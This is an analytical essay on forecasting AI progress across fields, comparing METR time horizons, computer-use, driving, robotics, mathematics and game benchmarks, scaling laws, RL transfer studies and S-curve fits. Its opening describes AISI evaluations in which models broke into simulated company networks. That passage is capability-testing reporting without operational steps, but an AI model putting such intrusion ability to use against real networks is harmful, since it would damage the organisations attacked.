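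AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into over many steps. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's ranges, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

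AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The range shows a large step between two generations of models, but it can't give a doubling time, because almost any amount of growth could produce a jump from no successes to all successes. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, letting them reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines. Nobody was defending the network, either. However, AISI thinks that bigger budgets or better software around the model would improve the results.

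### Computer use

METR's visual computer-use data came partly from OSWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates a desktop with mouse and keyboard, working from screenshots. In mid-2025, models' horizons on visual computer use were about one to two and a half minutes, 40 to 100 times shorter than the comparison horizon of about 100 minutes. METR attributed much of the gap to the models' difficulty perceiving what was on the screen.

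The leading models have since come close to saturating the original benchmark. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version, but the median task there takes a person only about two minutes. The new benchmark has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one of them, the model has to read the company's guidelines, collect amounts from receipts and bank records, find employee details in an old report, and act on an e-mail that arrives halfway through and changes what it should do.

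XLANG Lab reports two scores. Full completion requires a model to meet every checkpoint in a task, and tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for the checkpoints the model does meet. Opus 4.8, the best model tested, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. XLANG Lab describes full completion as a hard "last mile", but the two scores for Opus 4.8 imply that it averaged only about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete, so most of its failures were well short of completion.

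The gap between 83.5% on the old benchmark and 20.6% on the new one is about what METR's formula predicts for the same horizon on both. With a slope of 0.6, a model that completes 83.5% of two-minute tasks has a horizon of 13 minutes, and a model that completes 20.6% of 96-minute tasks has a horizon of 20 minutes. These figures are rough because they treat every task as having the median length.

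The two estimates, 13 and 20 minutes, can also be used to check whether the lag is constant. If the horizon was two minutes in July 2025 and doubled every four months, it should have reached about 13 minutes by June 2026, when XLANG Lab released its benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours a few months earlier, which is 36 to 55 times as long as the two estimates. The gap therefore seems to have stayed near the lower end of its 2025 range while both fields advanced several-fold.

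There is some reason to doubt this agreement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. If those tasks average half an hour, the horizon is about seven minutes and the gap is a hundredfold. No model completed a task over 163 minutes, though the formula predicts a few successes. XLANG Lab also found that tasks people find easy are often hard for the models, which makes human time a less convincing measure of difficulty. But even a seven-minute horizon would mean at least one and a half doublings in eleven months, so computer use has clearly improved faster than METR's figure for driving.

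Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives GPT-6 Astra's OSWorld 2.0 score as 72.6%, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures look much more like partial scores than full-completion scores. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5%, so 65.7% and then 72.6% would be steady progress. On full completion, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to jump from 13% to 65.7% in one step. Plotting 72.6% on the same curve as the earlier full-completion score of 20.6% would misleadingly show computer use more than tripling within months.

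Models can do much of their computer-use work by writing code. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its steps on code, programming interfaces and file operations, while Opus 4.7 divided its steps evenly between these and the graphical interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) presents a system for running models on long tasks that includes a separate channel for commands typed directly to the machine. A better coding model will therefore score higher on computer use even if its ability to read the screen and control the mouse hasn't improved. This may explain part of the agreement between the two trends.

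### Driving and robots

Driving has no list of tasks with known lengths, so METR estimated the horizon from Tesla drivers' reports of how often they had to intervene. If interventions come at random and the average time between them is *m*, the chance of driving for a time *t* without one is e^(−*t*/*m*). The 50% horizon is therefore *m* × ln 2, or about 0.69 *m*, so it doubles when *m* doubles.

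Reliability matters far more in self-driving than in coding. Suppose a system needs help once an hour on average, and a taxi company will accept at most one intervention in 10,000 ten-minute trips. The system would have to average about 1,670 hours between interventions, which is 10.7 doublings away. That would take about three and a half years at three doublings a year, but nearly 18 years at Tesla's rate of 0.6 doublings a year.

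The estimate of 0.6 doublings a year is uncertain. Drivers who volunteer such reports aren't a random sample, and they may let the system handle harder roads as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. In METR's preliminary analysis, the system improved sixfold in three years, or about 0.9 doublings a year. That would still be much slower than software.

The figure also covers only Tesla's system, which is not the most advanced. Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in several American cities when METR did the study, but METR could not include it because Waymo's public safety data cover crashes and injuries, not interventions. Crashes matter more than interventions, but they are so rare that trends take a long time to detect. If a fleet had 25 serious crashes in one year and improved at Tesla's rate, the expected number over the same distance the next year would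 be 16 or 17. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The finding that driving improves slowly therefore rests on Tesla's record up to 2025, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that it holds for Waymo, or for either company in 2026.

The evidence on how well robots handle objects is thinner still. A METR researcher has informally estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. GPT-5, a model of about the same age, had a software horizon of a little over two hours, about 70 times as long. The coffee figure is for a general language model, so it doesn't show what the best purpose-built robot systems can do.

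More importantly, we can't calculate a rate of improvement from one figure at one date. Going from two minutes to an hour takes 4.9 doublings, which would take 20 months if the figure doubled every 4 months and more than eight years if it doubled every 20 months. To find out which rate is closer, researchers would have to test each new generation of systems on the same physical tasks, using comparable robots. Laboratories mostly show their own robots doing tasks they chose themselves, so the videos, though impressive, can't be used to measure a trend.

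### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

Two benchmarks whose top scores rose from near zero seem to offer a simpler comparison. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and Business Today's *OpenAI has announced GPT 6 Astra, says the “AGI era” has arrived* gives GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 as 97.6%. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small game-like worlds, where it has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People solve essentially all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026 and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

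Scores on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark, took 14 months to rise, while scores on ARC-AGI-3, the game benchmark, took less than six. In log-odds, the quantity in METR's formula, FrontierMath scores rose by about 0.5 a month and ARC-AGI-3 scores by about 1.1. This doesn't necessarily mean that models learned to explore games twice as fast as they learned mathematics.

The FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. The 5% was on the original 50 problems. The 97.6% was on a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. A mistake in the answer key can lower a score, because a model that solves the problem gets no credit, so some of the rise may be due to the corrections. They can't explain most of it, since GPT-6 Astra missed only about one problem out of 43.

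ARC-AGI-3 scores are hard to compare because they depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory and tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another on the same day, and many headlines gave the higher figure. As Business Standard explains, the standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, so that ARC Prize can compare companies on equal terms. The other harness lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Changing the harness raised the score by 6.4 in log-odds, more than the 5.8 that the best standard score had gained since March. Plotting the 99.9% on the same line as March's standard score of 0.5% would therefore count the effect of the harness as part of five months of progress.

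The two rates wouldn't be comparable even with fixed problems and a fixed harness. In Epoch AI's formula, the log-odds of success rise at the rate of capability growth multiplied by the benchmark's slope, which is steeper when tasks are closer in difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 scores may therefore have risen faster only because its tasks are more similar in difficulty. Neither benchmark has a scale of human time that would distinguish this effect from faster capability growth, so the scores show that both abilities improved very quickly but not which improved faster.

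### Which fields get benchmarks

METR warns that the fields in its comparison aren't a representative sample of what people do. Researchers tend to build benchmarks for tasks that are easy to score and that they expect AI to master fairly soon, since a benchmark can't be used to compare models while they all score zero.

The second preference can make rates of progress look more uniform than they are. Suppose two skills must each improve 64-fold before models begin to succeed at them, and one doubles every 4 months and the other every 20. The first will take two years and the second ten. A researcher who wants a benchmark to be informative within two years will build it for the first skill. If everyone reasons this way, a survey of benchmarks will show rapid progress in every skill it covers.

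The preference for tasks that are easy to score also shaped a benchmark designed to be realistic. XLANG Lab tried to collect tasks through interviews with professionals but found this too expensive on a large scale, and a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the final set. When a task had too many acceptable outcomes for a program to recognise, they tightened the instructions or dropped it. Other AI models judge less than 12% of the total score. These decisions are reasonable, since an unreliable score would be worse, but each removes some of the vagueness of ordinary office work. METR found that agents did worse on messier software tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

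If benchmark tasks are always, say, five times easier for AI than real tasks of the same length, every measured horizon is five times too long but the doubling time is correct. A forecaster who needs only the rate of progress can still use the benchmark in that case. The doubling time will also be wrong if developers train their models on tasks that resemble the benchmark, because the gap between the test and real work then widens every year. Adjusting the existing curves also can't provide a rate for fields that have no curve.

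Test designers are not especially good at predicting what AI will soon master, which limits the bias somewhat. AISI built Zero Energy to be its hardest test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. But these errors are mostly in fields where researchers already expected progress. Nobody has measured a doubling time for nursing, managing a team or settling a dispute between neighbours. Success in these fields is expensive to judge and few researchers expect it soon, so a typical unmeasured field probably improves more slowly than the measured ones.

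## What makes fields advance together, and what drives them apart?

Most benchmark scores rise together, and one statistical dimension captures about half of their variation. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and improving each one takes unrelated work. But customers want a model that can do many things, so developers do all of that work and the scores still rise together.

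AI subfields have seemed to advance separately at some times and together at others. AlphaGo could play only Go, but early large language models, trained on loosely filtered web text, beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

In the shared-driver model, fields advance together in the deep world because *g*, the factor they share, rises. In the contingent world, the field-specific terms all rise at once because the same companies pay for progress in each field. Benchmarks correlate positively and the first component is large in both cases. Adjusting for release dates doesn't separate the two explanations, because a rich developer can buy more of every ability, and its models would then lead in every field even among models released in the same month.

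The deep and contingent explanations differ about fields that nobody is paying to improve. Progress in coding would predict progress in those fields only if the deep explanation is right. Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. For example, ARC-AGI-3's small game worlds may have been unusual in March 2026, but any developer could build similar games to train on once the test was public.

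Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent explanation, partly because Claude models are stronger at agentic work than at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be wasteful if one ability determined performance in every field. Neither fact is conclusive, since training on one industry's material might still improve a model in other fields. More direct evidence comes from training a model in one field and testing it in others.

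### Computing power

Computing power is the clearest shared cause. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained one kind of neural network, the transformer, on images, videos and computer-generated mathematics problems, and compared the results with earlier ones for text. All of them roughly followed the same formula:

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

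L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of data, and C is the amount of computation used in training. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which reflects randomness in the data that no model could predict. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as computation grows. C₀ and the exponent α are constants that depend on the kind of data.

| Kind of data | Exponent α | Fall in reducible loss with ten times the computation | Computation needed to halve the reducible loss |
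|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.048 | 10% | 1.9 million times as much |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% | 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% | 140 times |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 32% | 60 times |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% | 40 times |

The same increase in computation therefore has very different effects on different kinds of data, and the sensitivities *b* in the shared-driver model are meant to capture these differences. The text row exaggerates the contrast because its exponent describes the total loss, including an irreducible part that nobody could estimate. The two image rows also differ by almost a factor of two, so the exponent isn't a fixed property of a field.

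Henighan and colleagues found more uniformity in how best to use a larger compute budget. For every kind of data they studied, the ideal model size grew roughly as C^0.7, where C is the compute budget. Later research on text put this exponent nearer 0.5, but the similarity across fields suggests that developers can reuse a training recipe from one field in another. On mathematics problems harder than those in the training data, however, large models did no better than small ones that had performed equally well on the training problems.

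*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) suggests why exponents might differ, though it deals with the amount of training data instead of computation. The correlation between words *n* places apart in a text falls roughly as n^(−β). As the context grows to *n* words, the avoidable uncertainty about the next word shrinks as n^(−γ). A model trained on P words can detect only correlations larger than the statistical noise, about P^(−1/2). It can therefore use context out to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)), and its avoidable loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). For a collection of Wikipedia articles, β is 0.94 and γ is 0.27, which gives an exponent of 0.14 and agrees with the measured curve. More data would help at a different rate in a field whose data had different statistics.

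A lower loss also doesn't mean an equal improvement in what people care about. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), ten times the computation reduced the image generators' loss by 26% to 31%, but the share of image pieces they predicted wrongly fell by only about 2%.

Fields also receive different amounts of computation. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train notable AI models grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, while for notable language models it grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017. Much of that difference arose because the largest language models started well behind the largest models in other fields and caught up around 2020. After that, they grew about fivefold a year. Someone who used language models as a proxy in 2019 would have mistaken a one-off shift of resources for the pace of AI overall. The mistake would have affected forecasts of ability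 too, since Epoch attributes about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to greater scale.

### Methods and researchers

Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated eight months for language, with an interval of 5 to 14. The central estimates imply efficiency gains of about 2.5-fold a year for vision and 2.8-fold for language. The true rates could still differ widely, since the interval for vision runs from 1.4-fold to eightfold a year.

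A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), makes the comparison harder to interpret. It tested individual innovations in language models and found that most had modest effects. The largest gain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, and this gain grew with the amount of computation a developer used. If this holds elsewhere, methods don't improve at the same rate for all developers, and a field that trains small models will gain less from the same invention.

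Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to explain the output of the whole field with one equation:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. α is set at 0.20 because about 80% of the value added by American research organisations goes to employees. A doubling of computing power every two years then contributes 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, doublings of output a year. This equals one doubling per decade, the rate at which AI papers and patents had grown.

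On Douglas and Verstyuk's scale, chess ratings and scores on machine-learning benchmarks both doubled every two and a half to three years. They suspect that they underestimated the computing power available to AI, because they assumed that AI's share of all computing stayed constant. Sales by the chipmaker Nvidia rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If computing power for AI doubled every six months, the rate that one study estimated for the training of milestone AI models between 2010 and 2022, the equation gives one doubling every two and a half years, before counting any growth in the number of researchers.

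This somewhat supports the idea that computing power and researchers drive many parts of AI at once. But all the series rise over time, so almost any growing input would fit them fairly well. The doubling times also depend on how one converts a chess rating or an error rate into a quantity that can double. Subfields could still differ widely even if the fit is good for the field as a whole.

### Training in one field and testing in others

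Since 2025, several groups have trained language models by reinforcement learning in one field and measured how their performance changed in others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The training had raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the fields it covered and lowered it by an average of 3.2 points in other fields. The effect varied widely between models. One gained 30 points in the field it was trained in and lost 23 elsewhere, while eight got worse even in the fields they were trained in.

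The developers of those models used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-based questions from many subjects. The mathematics copy improved at code, but both it and the code copy got worse at questions about medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. The copy trained on knowledge-based questions improved at mathematics but, oddly, got worse at knowledge-based questions.

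In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models of two sizes in six fields, with 3,000 examples from each. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training examples came from other fields. They improved much less at logic puzzles, tracing what a program does and answering questions about tables unless they were trained on those tasks directly. The researchers' explanation is that the models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training brought out what they had learned.

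The same study compared two models of the same size. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on a mathematics competition and 0.5% on Zebra Puzzle, a set of logic puzzles about, say, who lives in which house. The model that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six fields scored 34.9% on the mathematics and 45.2% on the puzzles. Some of the gap on the puzzles may reflect familiarity with the required answer format, but a forecaster who used mathematics as a proxy for logic would have ranked the two models in the wrong order on logic.

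*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also found that models improve easily at mathematics and code. Models trained on ordinary chat requests, with another model grading the replies, gained almost as much in mathematics and code as models trained on mathematics with checked answers. Gains in those two fields are therefore weak evidence of what a developer worked on.

Studies of the same pair of fields have produced conflicting results. Training on mathematics improved coding in Hu and colleagues' experiment and in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which taught models to pick the best of several answers. It helped coding only marginally in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), where larger models also got worse at logic puzzles, and it often reduced coding performance in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025). The difficulty of the problems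 may matter. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues switched to harder mathematics problems, scores rose from 15.8% to 21.7% on a mathematics competition but fell from 82.3% to 73.1% on a simple coding test.

Whether fields advance together also depends on the starting model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training data, its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 33.1% to 46.2%. Nobody could have inferred these effects from the mathematics scores alone.

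Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In the simplest version of their theory, training keeps the strategies that worked on the training problems, in the same proportions to one another, and drops the rest. Suppose a model solves problems by algebra 50% of the time, by exhaustive search 30% and by simulation 20%. If training on mathematics keeps only algebra and search, their shares rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. The success rate then rises from 30% to 37.5% on a new task that only search can solve, but falls from 20% to zero on a task that requires simulation.

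Results from real models are more mixed. After training, the model used fewer strategies per question, averaging 2.66 instead of 3.24 across 240 questions. But about 13% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. These may include both new strategies and ones the original model rarely used.

All of these experiments used fairly small models. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, worked with a much larger one, Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters. They trained it on 1,700 coding tasks and tested it on six coding benchmarks whose tasks didn't overlap with the training set. Its scores rose on all six:

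| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |

All three researchers work for Surge AI, the company that supplied the training tasks. The gain on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks take hours, was also only four tasks out of 20, from one to five. Still, the six gains together are far too large to be chance. Mehta and colleagues think the model mainly learned to finish work properly, by meeting every requirement, testing its own results and not breaking what already worked.

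Those habits ought to be useful outside programming, but the study tested only coding. It does mention earlier work by the same group that found transfer in the other direction. A model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3% after training on long office tasks that contained no software engineering. Forecasters who rely on coding would learn more from an experiment that trained a large model on coding and tested it on office work, law and laboratory planning.

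### From language to robots

Robots are a harder test because they have to move as well as understand. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by further training models that had learned from images and text on the web, this time on recordings of robots. DeepMind represented the robot's movements as strings of numbers, so the model could produce them the same way it produced words. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier system that had learned mainly from robot recordings.

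Web data helped the robot recognise things and interpret instructions. It could pick out an object that appeared in none of the recordings, because the model had been trained on web images of it. But Google DeepMind found that the web data added no new motions to those in the recordings. Progress in language models can thus speed up one part of robotics while barely affecting another. RT-2 also doesn't show that a better coding model makes a better robot, since its advantage came from images and general text.

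### What drives fields apart

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A computer can run a program against tests, although *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* notes that faulty programs can pass and correct ones can fail. Science answers are harder to check, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues needed another model to judge them. After removing doubtful and unsuitable questions, they kept 3,600 of 232,000 science questions. For code, they kept 18,100 of about 32,000.

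Long projects make the problem worse if the only feedback is success or failure at the end. When a model makes eight attempts at a task with a 5% chance of success each time, all eight fail about two thirds of the time, and it learns nothing. Mehta and colleagues avoided this by giving partial credit for each requirement the program met. A list of requirements is much harder to write for a negotiation or a year of teaching. A coding-based proxy is therefore likely to overstate progress in management, teaching, diplomacy and much legal advice. Model-graded training has worked on chat requests, which suggests that the gap could narrow, though a grader can only reward good work that it can identify.

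Scarce training data also holds some fields back. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code and discussion of what went wrong, whereas Google needed 13 robots and 17 months to record about 130,000 episodes for its robot model RT-1. Coding scores are therefore likely to overstate progress in robotics, in trades whose methods nobody has written down and in languages with little text online. A shortage of data needn't be permanent, though. Developers can use a computer to generate as many logic puzzles as they want, and once Cheng, Hao and colleagues did this, performance rose quickly.

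Physical action would be slow to learn even with perfect feedback. Cheng, Huang and colleagues' training run produced about 1.6 million answers in 200 steps. A robot that took five minutes for each attempt would need more than 15 years to make as many attempts. Developers can use many robots at once or train them in simulation, but robots are expensive and simulations get details of touch and friction wrong. Progress in housework, construction, surgery and much laboratory work should therefore lag behind progress in coding, except for the parts that consist of planning and reading.

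The reliability a field requires affects when AI becomes useful there more than it affects how fast AI improves. In coding, a developer can run a model many times and keep the attempt that passes the tests. On the BoxNet puzzle, the Qwen model that Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained solved 9.9% of problems on the first try and 51.0% within 1,024 tries. A surgeon or driver can't make repeated attempts and keep the best one. A forecaster who treats a 50% success rate as the threshold for usefulness will therefore predict useful AI much too early in unsupervised driving, aviation and medical treatment. The error will be smaller for drafting and research, where a person can discard a bad result.

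Commercial focus can also make coding advance faster than other fields. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, describes a shift from simulated physical control to reasoning in language. If the people who built robot simulators now build coding environments, effort has moved from robotics to coding. A coding-based proxy would then overstate progress in robotics and in any field with few paying customers, such as the study of rare languages or diseases.

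Commercial focus is the easiest cause to reverse. If developers saw accounting as the next large market, they could buy data and hire accountants, and accounting might improve faster than coding for a few years. Coding scores would then understate progress in accounting. Developers have no similarly quick way to meet the demands of physical action and high reliability, so a forecaster should expect the lags they cause to last longer.

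### Deep or contingent?

The evidence fits something between a purely contingent world and a purely deep one. Broad pretraining improves results in many fields at once, while reinforcement learning mostly improves them in the fields it covers and a few related ones. Training on office work improved software engineering, and web images and text helped robots with unfamiliar objects, which would be hard to explain in a purely contingent world. But a model that excels at competition mathematics scored 0.5% on logic puzzles, and the same mathematics training improved one model and harmed another on the same tasks, which shouldn't happen in a purely deep world.

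If that is right, how closely fields advance together depends on how developers make progress. When gains came mainly from larger models and more text, progress in coding was a reasonable guide to progress in other language work. Reinforcement learning has since contributed more of the gains in coding, which probably makes coding a worse guide. I would treat this view as tentative in a forecast, because most of the experiments used small models and a single field, while the leading developers train much larger models on many fields at once and publish little about what carries over from one field to another.

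Another reason for caution is that fields benefit unequally from training in other fields. Models often get better at mathematics and code when they train on something else, but they seldom get better at law, medicine or logic puzzles when they train on mathematics or code. Coding scores would therefore rise in almost any year when AI advanced, including years when many other fields did not improve.

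## How can one tell which phase of growth a technology is in?

Even a proxy that follows the rest of AI closely is useful for forecasting only while its own growth lasts. New technologies often improve slowly at first, then very fast, and then hardly at all. Researchers who have studied the same METR chart disagree about which phase language models are in.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

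A quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same percentage in every equal period:

x(t) = x₀ × e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting value and k the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k, and nothing in the formula limits how large x can get. An S-curve has a ceiling, A. Its most common form is the logistic curve:

L(t) = A / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

At the midpoint t₀, also called the inflection point, L is half of A and grows by the largest amount per year. Long before the midpoint, the S-curve is almost identical to the exponential A × e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the first by the second gives the fraction of the exponential that the S-curve reaches:

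1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀)))

Three doublings before the midpoint, e^(k(t − t₀)) is 1/8, so the fraction is 8/9 and the S-curve is only 11% too low. With a ceiling of 100, the two curves run as follows:

| Doubling times before or after the midpoint | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 12.5 | 11 | 11% |
| 2 before | 25 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 before | 50 | 33 | 33% |
| At the midpoint | 100 | 50 | 50% |
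| 1 after | 200 | 67 | 67% |
| 2 after | 400 | 80 | 80% |

METR's measurements are too noisy to show shortfalls of this size. In January 2026, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480, and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The error is about a factor of two in each direction. A model at the midpoint of an S-curve would have half the time horizon that the exponential predicts, which is about the edge of such an interval.

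In practice the gap is even harder to see, because nobody knows the true exponential. The analyst has to estimate it from the same measurements, and the slowdown lowers the estimate. Suppose 14 models released one doubling time apart follow an S-curve perfectly, with the last one at the midpoint. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space, the best straight line through them explains 99.8% of the variation, and the last model is only 29% below the line. METR's original exponential trend explained 98% of the variation in its data, which is an excellent fit but doesn't rule out an S-curve that is halfway to its ceiling.

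### Comparing fits, finding breaks and testing on the past

The simplest way to identify a phase is to fit several curves to the data and compare their errors. A more flexible curve will nearly always have smaller errors, so statisticians add a penalty for each adjustable number. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is a common choice:

AIC = N × ln(mean squared error) + 2p

N is the number of observations and p is the number of adjustable parameters. A lower AIC is better, but differences of less than about two don't mean much. The AIC penalizes extra parameters, but it still measures how well a curve fits past data, and two curves that fit the past equally well can diverge completely afterwards.

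Another method looks for a break, meaning a date at which the trend changes slope. The analyst fits

y(t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

where τ is the date of the break. The last term is zero until then, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Epoch AI found a break of this kind in its capabilities index. After April 2024 the best score rose by about 15 points a year, almost twice as fast as before. METR's time horizon has also doubled faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019.

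An analyst who tests many dates for a break in a trend can easily find one by accident. Suppose the trend is perfectly steady and each of ten dates has a 5% chance of looking like a significant break. If the tests were independent, the analyst would find at least one false break 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but still well above 5%.

Adding new tasks can also change the measured trend. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter on the new collection, while GPT-5's was 55% longer, so the trend became steeper without any change in the models.

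It also takes time to distinguish a faster pace from a single jump. Suppose an index that has been rising by 10 points a year either jumps 5 points overnight and then continues at its old pace, or starts rising by 20 points a year. After six months, it is 10 points higher in both cases. After a year, it is 15 points higher in the first case and 20 in the second.

The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic has this problem. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which accepts the acceleration and finds it alarming, concedes that the results for public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace. The faster pace appears only when unreleased models are included, and the newest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to 1.9 times. The change is much smaller for OpenAI's models, so a break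 at one developer may not extend to the whole industry. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

A forecaster can also test a rule on past data before trusting it. Farmer and Lafond did this with the costs of 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes every year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks never wear off. If K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster knows m past yearly changes, the typical error of a forecast s years ahead is roughly

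K × √(s + s²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the average rate. When that rate is estimated from five past changes, the typical error five years ahead is almost three times the error one year ahead. Farmer and Lafond tested this by making forecasts from many past dates, using only the data available at each date, and comparing them with what happened. The errors were about as large as the formula implies.

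This approach doesn't require identifying the phase, because it treats a change of pace as one more source of error. But it needs long records of many technologies. METR's chart covers seven years of one technology, and Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which may behave differently from abilities.

### The dispute over METR's trend

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) challenged METR's exponential trend by fitting an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth is fastest, was 6 June 2025, so by this estimate growth was already slowing. The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential (mean squared errors of 27 and 340). The S-curve has one more parameter, but it still has the better AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes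 extra parameters (56 compared with 91, where lower is better).

This comparison measures errors in minutes, which gives the S-curve an advantage. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve that minimises those errors, while METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, which amounts to minimising percentage errors. An error of ten minutes is 6% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon but nearly twice GPT-4's horizon, so a test in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable for this reason.

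They also offer an explanation of why growth could look exponential and then stop. In their theory, overall ability is the product of several technologies, each of which follows an S-curve:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − nα)

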